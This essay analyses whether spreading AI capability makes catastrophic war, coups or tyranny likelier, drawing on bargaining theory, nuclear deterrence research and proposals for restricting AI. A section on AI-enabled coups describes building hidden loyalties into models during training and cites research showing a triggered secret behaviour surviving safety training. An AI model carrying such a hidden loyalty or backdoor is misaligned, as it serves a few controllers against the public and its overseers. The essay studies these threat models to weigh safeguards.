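Fearon looked for things that could block a peaceful deal. One is a stake that nobody can divide, such as the Spanish throne, over which France and Prussia quarrelled before their war of 1870. He found this explanation unconvincing because governments can usually add money or concessions on other issues. Powell went further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Even when a stake can't be divided, two sides could draw lots with the same odds as a war and avoid the destruction. They don't because the loser would refuse to accept the result, so the underlying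 problem is trust.

Hidden information is a more serious obstacle. If both people in the 100-dollar example are certain they would win, fighting seems worth 80 dollars to each, and no split can satisfy both. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to bluff, and revealing a real advantage may destroy it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chance of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence but could not explain its plans without spoiling them.

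In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between AI systems and people, and argues that such a war would be unusually likely, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Two human groups that both rely on AI would face the same difficulty. Open-weight models reduce it somewhat, because each side can test the model the other is using. But testing the model doesn't show how the other side has altered it, how many copies that side can run, or which weak points that side has found.

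### When one side is about to grow stronger

Two sides that agree on their relative strength today can still fight because they know it will change. Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A has a chance p of winning a war now, but B is getting stronger, so A's chance will fall to p − d in the second period. The winner of a war keeps the prize from then on, and fighting a war reduces A's payoff by c in either period.

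By fighting now, A can expect 2p − c. If A waits, the most B can offer is the whole of the first prize, which is 1. In the second period B will give up only what A could get by fighting then, which is p − d − c. A's choice is therefore:

fight now: 2p − c

wait: 1 + p − d − c

The cost c appears in both lines and cancels out, so fighting pays when

d > 1 − p

If p is 0.7, A attacks only if the shift is larger than 0.3. Before the cost c, a shift of 0.4 makes fighting now worth 1.4 and waiting worth 1.3, so A attacks. With a shift of 0.2, waiting is worth 1.5, so A keeps the peace.

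In the first case, B would promise A the whole prize now and 0.4 of it later to avoid a war, and both would be better off than if they fought. But both sides know that once B is stronger, it can give A 0.3 or less without provoking a war. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one of them cannot be trusted to keep it. Fearon points out that A can have reason to fight now even if it doesn't fear a later attack by B, because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later.

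Under this rule, the stronger A is today, the smaller the shift that makes it attack, because B can compensate A only out of what B would otherwise have had, which is little if A is dominant. If a government has a 95 per cent chance of defeating a militia, an expected fall of just over 5 percentage points in that chance is enough to make it attack. So a government that expects AI to strengthen its challengers may have reason to crush them early, even if it would remain far stronger than they are. This reasoning applies best to opponents that a government can defeat permanently. War can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, though a government might respond by policing everyone who has one.

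Powell showed that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of conflict. In each of them, power shifts too far and too fast for the weaker side to buy off the stronger one in time. In his version of the example there are many periods, both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present, and war permanently destroys a fraction f of the prize. War then breaks out if the shift, s, is large enough that

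s × (1 − f) > f

If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, no shift is large enough. But if one side could remove the other's advantage with a raid or a computer attack that destroyed only 2 per cent of the prize, a shift of little more than 2 points would be enough. A technology that makes attacks more precise and less destructive could therefore make them more tempting.

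AI could shift power quickly. Goldstein notes that steady increases in data and computing power can produce sudden jumps in ability, and that AI systems might speed up their own improvement. The leader might want to use its advantage before others catch up, and a government falling behind might attack before the gap became too wide, perhaps by sabotaging its rival's AI projects. Nobody knows yet how much a lead of several months in AI is worth on the battlefield, but if it changes the odds of winning by only a few points, a destructive war still makes no sense.

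Secrecy makes this worse. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, whose work is introduced in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, argue that shifts in power large enough to cause war usually come from a deliberate effort such as a nuclear weapons programme. The threat of attack will usually discourage an effort that rivals can see, but if the effort is hidden, they may attack on suspicion. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

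Fearon also describes a remedy, in which the rising side gives away part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, so that nobody had a reason to attack. AI models suit this remedy unusually well because a country can share a copy without losing its own. This is perhaps bargaining theory's best argument for spreading AI widely, at least among states. But a copy of the model would not give the rival the chips to run it on the same scale, and releasing it to everyone would also give it to groups that no government had meant to reassure.

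### Three sides or three hundred

Adding a third strong actor can remove the stable deal even when nobody hides anything and nobody's strength is about to change. Suppose three equally strong groups share a prize worth 1, and any two of them can certainly defeat the third, though each attacker would lose 0.1 in the fight. Two attackers would then have 0.8 left to share. However the three groups divide the prize, some pair holds two thirds of it or less, so that pair would gain by attacking the third.

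The equal split holds only if each attacker's losses from war would equal at least a sixth of the prize, or if each group expects its partner to turn on it next. Fear of betrayal can preserve a balance for a long time, but it can also produce shifting alliances, as in Afghanistan in the 1990s.

A government may be less willing to compromise when it faces more potential challengers. Fearon notes that a small state or group may fight a war it expects to lose to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. Governments can fight for a similar reason. In a 2006 study, the political scientist Barbara Walter found that governments were less likely to make concessions to separatists where more groups might make demands later. If AI gave fifty groups the ability to challenge a government, that government would have more reason to fight the first one.

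Powell describes a separate path to war, in which a state attacks because deterring a threat indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove it. If guarding against an armed neighbour costs 2 billion dollars a year and a war would cost 30 billion, the war looks cheaper once the threat seems likely to last more than about 15 years. More capable neighbours would raise the cost of guarding and lead states to make this calculation more often, although a war rarely removes the threat as completely as its planners expect.

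Actors may also be tempted to strike first. Fearon compares two states whose weapons favor surprise attacks to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot them in the back. If A's chance of winning is 0.65 when it attacks first and 0.35 when B does, and war costs each side 0.1 of the prize's value, then at least one side gains by attacking however they divide the prize. This is because the advantage of going first, 0.3, is larger than the combined cost of war, 0.2. Hacking may also favor surprise, since an attacker can use a flaw only until the defender finds it.

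Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first has often caused wars on its own. European leaders in 1914 greatly overrated this advantage, yet they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages mainly narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other problems more dangerous. He adds that leaders who care most about survival may become more cautious if new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely without favouring the attacker.

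### Whom to punish

Even without a deal, fear can keep the peace. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz distinguished two ways of discouraging an attack. Defence makes an attack too difficult, while deterrence makes it not worthwhile by threatening punishment afterwards. Deterrence can work even for a country with no defences at all, but only if the victim knows whom to punish.

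An attacker weighs the gain from an attack, G, against the punishment, L. What counts is how much attacking raises the risk of punishment. If q is the chance that a victim punishes a group that did attack, and r is the chance that it punishes the same group for somebody else's attack, then attacking pays when

G > (q − r) × L

Suppose an attack brings a gain of 10, the punishment is 100, and the victim has a 40 per cent chance of catching the right group. If the victim rarely punishes the innocent, so that r is 5 per cent, attacking raises a group's expected punishment by 35, which is enough to deter it. If there are many suspects and the victim often guesses wrongly, r might be 35 per cent. Attacking then raises the expected punishment by only 5, which is less than the gain, because the group would be punished almost as often if it did nothing.

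In a 2020 paper, Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky analysed deterrence when victims are unsure who attacked them. They found that when one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, victims blame it for more of the attacks, which makes attacking safer for everyone else. So in a world of many capable groups, each new aggressor could make all the others harder to deter.

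Governments have found it easier to trace missiles to their source than pathogens or computer attacks, because a missile has a visible launch point. AI could help investigators compare code, follow payments and analyse the genetic sequence of a virus. It could also help an attacker imitate another group's code, language or methods. It is unclear which effect will be larger, but a victim under pressure to respond within days may act before investigators finish.

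Some groups would not fear punishment even if everyone knew what they had done. A cell may have no territory to bomb, and its members may be willing to die. Once a war has begun, enemies often limit it by respecting obvious lines, such as a border or a ban on bombing cities. This works because both sides have something behind the line to lose. Goldstein worries that such limits would be harder to maintain with AI systems, which would have no cities or territory of their own. Many small human groups have none either.

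### What AI could do for negotiators

AI may also remove some of the obstacles to a deal. If wars come from mistaken estimates of strength, better analysis could bring the estimates closer together. If they come from promises that nobody can check, software that analyzes satellite images, shipping records and sensor data could reveal violations earlier. Two governments might even let an AI system they both trust inspect their secret sites and report only whether each side was keeping the agreement, so that each could prove its compliance without revealing its plans. AI could also search thousands of possible packages of terms for one that suits every party, which becomes much harder for human diplomats as the number of parties grows.

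These uses would help most with hidden information. They would help less with commitment problems, because people can detect a violation without being able to stop it. An AI arbitrator would need the power to enforce its rulings, and a party strong enough to ignore them would have little reason to grant it that power. Small groups would also have to let the inspectors in, which a secret cell would not do.

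Better information can even lead to war. Britain and France made concessions to Hitler for several years, hoping to find out what would satisfy him. As Britain learned more, it concluded that nothing it was willing to concede would be enough. Powell argues that misjudging Hitler's aims does not fully explain why the two countries fought Germany in 1939. An AI adviser that had correctly described those aims in 1936 might have led to an earlier, though perhaps smaller, war.

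Better surveillance could also upset the existing deterrence between nuclear states, which depends on their ability to retaliate after an attack, known as second-strike capability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how drones, undersea sensors and software that combines their data could track mobile missile launchers and submarines. A country that feared losing its weapons to a surprise attack might hand more decisions to machines, or fire first. The article argues that countries confident in their ability to retaliate have much less reason to take such risks. It recommends modest agreements like those the Cold War powers used to prevent accidents, and notes that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

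### Nuclear weapons as a test

Nuclear weapons are the best available evidence on whether spreading destructive power can bring peace, and Waltz is the best-known scholar to argue that it can. He pointed out in 1981 that the great powers had not fought a general war for 35 years. He argued that nuclear weapons make the destruction war would bring so frightening that states avoid anything that might lead to one. He also argued that a state that can punish any invader has less need to conquer land for security. He thought weak states would be at least as careful as strong ones, and expected that ten, twelve or eighteen states would one day have the weapons.

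Waltz thought a gradual spread of nuclear weapons was better than none, but also better than a rapid one, because states need time to learn to live with the weapons. Only seven countries had acquired them in 35 years. He also thought a world with two great powers was safer than one with several, because with several it is harder to tell who threatens whom and who should respond. Supporters of the thesis can quote his warning that "the biggest international dangers come from the strongest states".

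Scott Sagan replied that states do not control their weapons as carefully as the theory assumes. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book in which he and Waltz set out their disagreement, Sagan argued that more nuclear states would make the world less stable. Military organisations follow routines, protect their own interests and hide mistakes. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, crews at a missile site in Montana gave themselves the ability to launch without outside approval, and the American air force fired a test missile from California. New nuclear states may have less money for safeguards, and those with a rival next door may have only minutes to judge a warning.

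Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Sagan and Waltz an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once while Waltz has to be right every time. That overstates Sagan's advantage, since Waltz expected leaders to stop quickly if deterrence failed, and the wars that deterrence prevents count in his favor. The comparison depends on both how often wars happen and how many people they kill. If the great powers would otherwise fight one war a century that killed 20 million people, the average is 200,000 deaths a year. If nuclear weapons made such a war ten times rarer but it then killed 300 million, the average would rise to 300,000. So Waltz could be right that nuclear weapons prevent most large wars, and their spread could still increase average deaths.

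Statistical studies have not settled whether nuclear weapons keep the peace. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that war was far less likely when both states in a pair had nuclear weapons, but that war and smaller disputes were more likely when only one did. The first effect was suspiciously large, with two nuclear states estimated to be about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Bell and Miller (2013), in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation*, traced the exaggeration to a computational error.

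Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, redid the analysis with methods they considered more suitable and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to go to war than other pairs. Pairs with one nuclear state had more minor conflicts but not more wars, apparently because states widen their ambitions once they have the bomb. That finding is also in doubt, because the emboldening effect became much weaker when *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalysed the data, allowing for differences between pairs of states. The 2023 study did find that other states were less likely to start disputes with a nuclear state.

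The nine nuclear states form only 36 pairs, and some, such as Britain and France, would be at peace anyway. With so little evidence, researchers who find no statistically significant effect can't tell whether nuclear weapons have a moderate calming effect or none. They can say almost nothing about a nuclear war that has never happened.

Nuclear states may also shift their conflicts into indirect fighting. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of indirect conflict to the data and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to fight this way. This gives armed groups an opportunity, since rival powers that dare not fight each other directly may look for proxies, as the United States did when it armed the Afghan rebels against the Soviet army.

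Even if Waltz was right about nuclear weapons, AI differs from them in the ways that mattered most to his argument. Nuclear weapons spread slowly, and to governments, which have cities to lose and have mostly announced their arsenals. An open-weight model can reach thousands of unknown people in a day. Waltz also described a peace among large hierarchies, each with exclusive control of its own weapons, so his argument offers little support for the idea that flattening those hierarchies would make the world safer.

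### Small attacks that start large wars

Deterrence between large states can also fail because of what a small group does. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and his wife in Sarajevo in June 1914 was followed by a war that killed about nine million soldiers. Fearon's account of the crisis explains how the assassination could lead to war. Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hid how firmly Germany supported Austria-Hungary, because looking like the aggressor would have lost him support at home and in Britain. He therefore avoided asking directly what Britain would do. Britain's foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, the day after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.

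German leaders also feared that Russia was growing stronger and would dominate the Balkans within a few years, much as A fears B in the two-period example. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself, but it made German leaders more willing to risk one. The assassins created neither the secrecy nor the fear. But the same great powers had not fought one another during the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913, so the assassination may have mattered as well as the underlying tension.

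The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to war in a different way, since the United States knew within days who was responsible. It attacked Afghanistan in October, after the Taliban government refused to hand over al-Qaida's leader, Osama bin Laden. In 2003 it invaded Iraq, which had played no part in the attacks but whose alleged weapons seemed more frightening after them. The Costs of War project at Brown University estimates that the wars after 2001 in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen killed more than 900,000 people directly, about 300 times as many as the attacks did, and several million more through hunger, disease and other indirect causes.

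Many other governments and armed groups did that killing, and the wars in Syria and Yemen had causes of their own, so the hijackings can't account for the whole total. Still, nineteen hijackers drew a superpower into wars it probably would not otherwise have fought, at least not then. Al-Qaida had hoped to provoke such a reaction, so the threat of it could not deter them.

India and Pakistan show how the same thing can happen between two nuclear states. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. A militant group claimed the attack and then withdrew its claim. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and offered to join a neutral investigation. On 7 May India fired missiles at nine sites that it said militants used. The two countries fought with aircraft, missiles and drones for four days, killing dozens of people,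 before they agreed to a ceasefire.

The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026) concludes that nuclear deterrence has undoubtedly helped prevent a full-scale war between India and Pakistan since their nuclear tests of 1998. They still fought a limited war at Kargil in 1999 and had military crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. India's responses to militant attacks have also escalated. It did not strike Pakistan after gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008. In 2016 it sent soldiers on a raid into the part of Kashmir that Pakistan controls, in 2019 it bombed a target inside Pakistan proper, and in 2025 it hit targets in Pakistan's most populous province and then Pakistani air bases.

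Both governments have stopped in time on each occasion, which supports Waltz's view. But each crisis is another chance for a mistake, and Owen Toon and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a nuclear war between the two could kill 50 to 125 million people. If AI helps militants carry out more attacks or disguise who ordered them, the two countries will face such crises more often.

A supporter of the thesis can reply that the assassins of 1914 would not have started a war without the great powers' armies, and that an attack could not trigger as large a war between weaker states. That is true, but it supports the thesis only if states weaken before small groups grow stronger. The danger would be greater if governments kept their armies while cheap tools spread. After the ceasefire of May 2025, Indian officials said that India would treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war, which gives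 a handful of gunmen some influence over whether India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fight.

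## Would concentrating AI capability be safer?

The thesis compares a world where AI capability spreads with one where it stays concentrated, so its weaknesses favour restriction only if concentration is safer. Keeping the strongest AI from most people seems an obvious precaution if a few gunmen can bring two nuclear powers to the edge of war, but some people would still have it.

### Seizing power without soldiers

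Anyone who seizes power illegally needs other people to cooperate. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners confined Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argued in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that AI could remove the need for such people. The danger develops roughly like this:

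1. AI systems become able to do most of the work of soldiers, officials and engineers.
2. A few people, such as a company's executives or a head of government, gain control of these systems. They might openly order the systems to obey them, build in a hidden loyalty during training, or keep the strongest abilities in hacking, weapons design and planning for themselves.
3. They use the systems to plan the takeover, disable the armed forces and run the state afterwards.
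4. Nobody whose refusal would matter gets the chance to refuse.

Armies still consist mostly of people, so no government could complete these steps today. Researchers at Anthropic provided some experimental support for the idea of a hidden loyalty in 2024, when they showed that a model can keep a secret behaviour, triggered by a particular cue, through standard safety training. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and several parties to have access to the strongest systems. Those remedies need independent checks, which are harder to arrange inside a single secret project.

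Most coups kill few people, and a coup that AI made quick and complete might even avoid a civil war. The risk of mass death comes mainly from what the new rulers do afterwards.

### Attacking the leader

Concentrating AI in one state creates a different danger, because other states may act before they know how it turns out. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. People who favour a race assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that they make racing extremely dangerous.

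A decisive advantage would have to include the ability to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. A rival that saw an AI system with that ability coming would regard it as a threat to its existence, much like the declining side in Fearon's model. It would have to act before the system was finished, and could strike data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman think a state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, could not see the project, or believed they might win themselves.

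They conclude that the two sides face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 8, racing together 4, and holding back while the other races 0. If q is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint pays when

10q > 8q + 4(1 − q)

which means that q must be above two thirds. Inspections that raise each side's confidence above that level could therefore stop the race without changing what either side wants.

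The argument assumes that AI would give one country a sudden advantage, which rivals would race for or use force to prevent. If AI makes a country stronger gradually, rivals can keep up. The historical record on preventive attacks is also mixed. American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, but Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi side, argued in 2011 that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before.

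### Tyranny without an end

Dictatorships usually end because soldiers change sides, crowds fill the streets, the economy fails or a foreign army invades. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on democracy, finds that elites gave up power because they needed willing soldiers and educated workers, and because growth narrowed the gap between rich and poor, which left elites with less to fear from voters. Large-scale automation could reverse all three conditions. AI could also help autocrats find out what is going on in their own countries, which they have long struggled to do.

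How long a tyranny lasts matters as much as how brutal it is. Suppose a regime kills an average of 50,000 of its people a year and has a one in 20 chance of falling each year. On average, it will last 20 years and kill a million people. If AI cuts the yearly chance of its fall to one in 200, it will last 200 years and kill ten million on average.

But a secure ruler may have less reason to kill. In a 2004 study of wars since 1945, Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay found that governments were much more likely to kill civilians on a huge scale when fighting guerrillas, especially those with wide public support. A government that could find every rebel might imprison a few thousand people instead of destroying villages. That would be terrible, but it would not be catastrophic conflict. However, rulers who already had firm control, such as Stalin, committed some of the worst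 mass killings, and there is little reason to expect AI to make such rulers less brutal.

### The case for restriction

One of the best-known cases for keeping dangerous AI capability in few hands is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former CEO of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They think a technology should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers. If it favours attackers but does only local damage, they call the question debatable. They would limit its spread if it favours attackers and the harm can grow without a clear limit, as with an engineered disease.

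They think attackers have the advantage in biology and in hacking critical infrastructure, where old software may go unpatched for decades because the system cannot stop running or the developer has gone out of business.

Their plan to keep such capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states borrows from controls on nuclear material and chemical weapons. Governments would track advanced AI chips, partly by making the chips report their location, and would prevent smuggling. AI companies would protect their models' weights from theft and screen requests for misuse.

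But model weights are much harder to control than uranium, because a thief can copy them without anyone noticing a loss. Tracking advanced chips also would not stop people from running smaller models on ordinary graphics cards. And since a Chinese company now publishes the best open-weight model, American rules alone could not keep strong models out of terrorists' hands. The plan depends on China fearing terrorists with AI as much as the United States does.

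For large states, Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence through sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to gain sole control of advanced AI should expect rivals to disrupt its project by hacking or, if that fails, by bombing data centres. They believe this threat already exists. To keep deterrence stable, they want governments to say clearly what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of what happens inside.

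Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Katzke and Futerman that a bid for monopoly would invite attack. They reject a single national project for that reason, noting that satellites could easily spot it. The two groups disagree about what should hold rivals back. Hendrycks and colleagues think treaties without the threat of force will fail, because armies want the abilities a treaty would ban. Katzke and Futerman think inspections can work because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI.

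Relying on sabotage to keep the peace is risky. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show whether a team inside has found a much better algorithm, so a rival may strike too late or over a false alarm. Powell's model suggests that cheap, precise attacks are tempting because they destroy so little. The Osirak strike suggests that a damaged programme may continue in secret, leaving rivals unable to judge how close it is to success.

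Bostrom goes further than Hendrycks and colleagues on controlling individuals. In his vulnerable world paper, he considered what it would take to stop every small group if a black ball appeared. He imagined everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would monitor the recordings and alert human officers, who could intervene within minutes. A global authority would also have to be able to enforce the rules, because one country that refused to police its people could put everyone at risk. He gave the system deliberately sinister names and accepted that a government could abuse it. He did not recommend building it now, but thought it might be worth being able to introduce something like it quickly.

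A simple calculation shows why he imagined something so extreme. Suppose 1,000 groups could each cause a catastrophe, each has a one in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year, and every attempt succeeds unless the police stop it. The groups would make one attempt every ten years on average. To limit catastrophes to one every thousand years, the police would have to stop 99 of every 100 attempts. With 100,000 groups, they would have to stop 9,999 of every 10,000.

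A global authority strong enough to keep AI capability concentrated would itself be dangerous. In 1979, Vietnam's army drove out the Khmer Rouge, and Tanzania's drove out the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin. If a global authority turned tyrannical, no outside army would be left to remove it.

### If weapons favour attack

In an online forum debate about the same trade-off, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a writer named Felix argues that cheap and hugely destructive weapons would leave no choice but a monopoly, probably one shared by the United States and China. Threats of retaliation work between two powers but break down as the number of actors grows. Felix also rejects Buterin's hope that widespread defences could keep people safe, because attackers can put all their effort into the weakest point, for instance by releasing two diseases at once.

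Felix thinks most people would probably be all right under such a monopoly. If AI made goods and labour almost free, even rulers with a slight preference for other people's welfare could give everyone a good life at trivial cost. Rulers who cared about the public could also protect it from rulers who didn't by threatening to use the same weapons.

A reader drew the opposite conclusion in a reply, arguing that people also enjoy power over others, and that for many this desire is stronger than kindness. In the reader's view, ordinary people gained political rights when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, because the powerful had to take account of people who could hurt them. Their value as workers had never protected them, since a slave's work is valuable too. The reader therefore welcomed cheap weapons that could hurt the powerful, and doubted that any terrorist cell could use them to defeat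 an army.

The example of North Korea supports both sides of the argument. Felix uses it to show that even a weak state can stop a superpower from imposing its will. The reader notes that North Korea's citizens cannot make a comparable threat against their own government.

The historical claim that armed citizens protect democracy is doubtful. Von Knebel reports little correlation between heavily armed populations and democracy, and notes that Libyans, who had about 15 guns for every 100 people, still needed NATO's aircraft to overthrow Gaddafi. A supporter can answer that citizens only have to make repression harder, not defeat the government. That may be true of rifles, but if citizens had a weapon that could frighten a superpower's rulers, it would also be available to the few people who simply want to use it.

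But Felix's optimism is no better supported. Several twentieth-century governments let millions starve when they could have fed them. Being generous to people who have no power takes few resources, but neglecting them also has few consequences for those in charge.

### Several powerful actors, or a few locked functions

Most realistic proposals lie between a monopoly and free release. One is to leave capability with several powerful actors that check one another. If three companies and two governments have comparable systems, none of them can easily seize power, and one company's model can help audit another's suspicious model. Hadshar and Davidson argued in 2024 that merging the West's leading AI projects into one would probably be a mistake, largely because it would concentrate so much power.

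More projects also mean more places where weights can leak. If each project has a 2 per cent chance a year of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 2 per cent with one project, about 10 per cent with five and 33 per cent with 20. Having several projects does not remove the danger of war either. Nearly equal rivals have less reason to fear sudden domination, but each may also think it can win a race.

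A second option is to give everyone access to most of what AI can do but restrict the functions that matter most for mass killing. Very few people need help growing a dangerous virus, and vetted laboratories could still get it. This would reduce the danger from small groups and take little away from ordinary users, as long as the restrictions worked, but they often failed in the government tests of chatbots.

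Safeguards can also be built into open-weight models. In 2025 researchers at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The safeguard held up against long attempts to teach the model the missing knowledge, though the model could still use the information when a user supplied it. This protects against people who know little more about biology than the model does, but much less against experts, who could supply the missing information.

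Whoever controls access to the locked functions gains power, because they include the hacking and weapons skills that a plotter would want. If only one company or ministry could use them, it would have the kind of exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors warn about. Giving several organisations access, and keeping records that outsiders can inspect, would reduce that risk but create more ways for the skills to leak.

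### Warning defenders first

A third option is to let defenders use a new capability, or learn about its results, before anyone else. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed a letter urging organisations to repair old weaknesses during what they called the "defenders' window" (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). An unusually serious test of the idea followed within months.

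Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had used AI to find better attacks on a digital signature scheme, which proves who sent a message, and on a weakened version of a widely used encryption method. They published the details because the attacks did not affect any system in use. But on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had since separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

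They reported the weaknesses to the US government before telling the public, and they are withholding their methods. They say the public faces no immediate threat. Newer standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. Both companies moved their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Other defenders learned of the discovery in stages. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American secrets, issued a public warning on 2 December. Eight technology companies backed faster migration the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency had heard through classified channels, and its chief technology officer called the discovery new and valid (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms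 new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026). The head of Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, said his company had also been briefed on it (Ma, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, 2026).

The early warning gave defenders time, but outsiders can't tell how much because the companies are also keeping the dates secret. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that others will find them too. Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. If the same lag holds for code-breaking, small groups might be able to repeat the work in 2027, before hospitals and small firms have changed their systems. The cost of computing may slow them down. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not broken encryption but think they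 plausibly could with enough computing power.

Even a vague warning gives attackers clues. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, describes how one expert inferred from the algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out that the hidden discovery might be an attack on a widely used type of encryption. Soghoian thinks the silence is also causing panic, which could push organisations into hurried upgrades that break important systems. He would rather have the government brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, with the civilian standards agency in charge instead of the NSA.

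The case has also concentrated knowledge. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI code-breaking research at the NSA's request, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, though VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company did. The agency is also considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at important findings. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. VandeHei says the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

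For a while, the agency best placed to exploit a weakness is also among the few that know what it is. That seems acceptable in return for several months of preparation. It would be harder to justify if the agency kept useful weaknesses to itself, or if the secrecy continued after the repairs were finished. No published evidence shows that either has happened. The case is limited evidence about deaths, since nobody expects these weaknesses to kill people on a large scale by themselves. But it does show that rival companies can find the same danger, tell a government and hold back their methods, which people will need to do again if a model discovers something deadlier.

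### Delaying the release of weights

Developers could also delay publishing weights. If defenders repair a tenth of the remaining weak systems every month, they will have repaired 47 per cent after six months and 85 per cent after 18. Researchers and small firms eventually get the models, so the delay concentrates capability only for a time.

Delaying a model's release works only if defenders use the time and other developers wait too. Like Toner's adaptation buffer, it is a poor fit for biology, where most defences take years to build. With a fixed delay, developers would release the model on schedule whether or not anyone was ready. They could instead tie release to a condition, such as whether most DNA suppliers check their orders, but a company that wanted to keep its model private could always claim that the world was not ready.

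### Which deaths become likelier

| Arrangement | Deaths it makes less likely | Deaths it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Free release of the strongest models | Killing by an unchecked ruler | Attacks by small groups, civil wars in weak states |
| One project with a monopoly | Attacks by small groups | Killing by an unchecked ruler, a war to stop the project |
| Several powerful actors | Killing by an unchecked ruler | A war between them, attacks with leaked models |
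| Wide access with dangerous functions locked | Attacks by unskilled people | Abuse by those who hold the keys |
| Defenders first | Attacks that defenders can prepare for | Abuse of the head start |
| Delayed release of weights | Attacks in the first months | Attacks after release, if defences are late |

Only some of these entries are based on data. Governments' killing of civilians and the higher risk of civil war in weak states are well documented. No small group has killed a million people without an army, no state has fought a war over an AI project, and no one has used AI to seize a government, so the estimates for these events are judgements.

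Which option ranks as safer can depend entirely on those judgements. Suppose a monopoly has a 1 per cent chance each year of producing a regime that kills 30 million people, and free release has a 1 per cent chance each year of leading to an epidemic that kills 20 million. The monopoly is then worse, with 300,000 expected deaths a year compared with 200,000 for free release. If the monopoly's probability were 0.5 per cent instead, its expected deaths would fall to 150,000 and it would be the safer choice, and nobody knows either probability to within a factor of ten.

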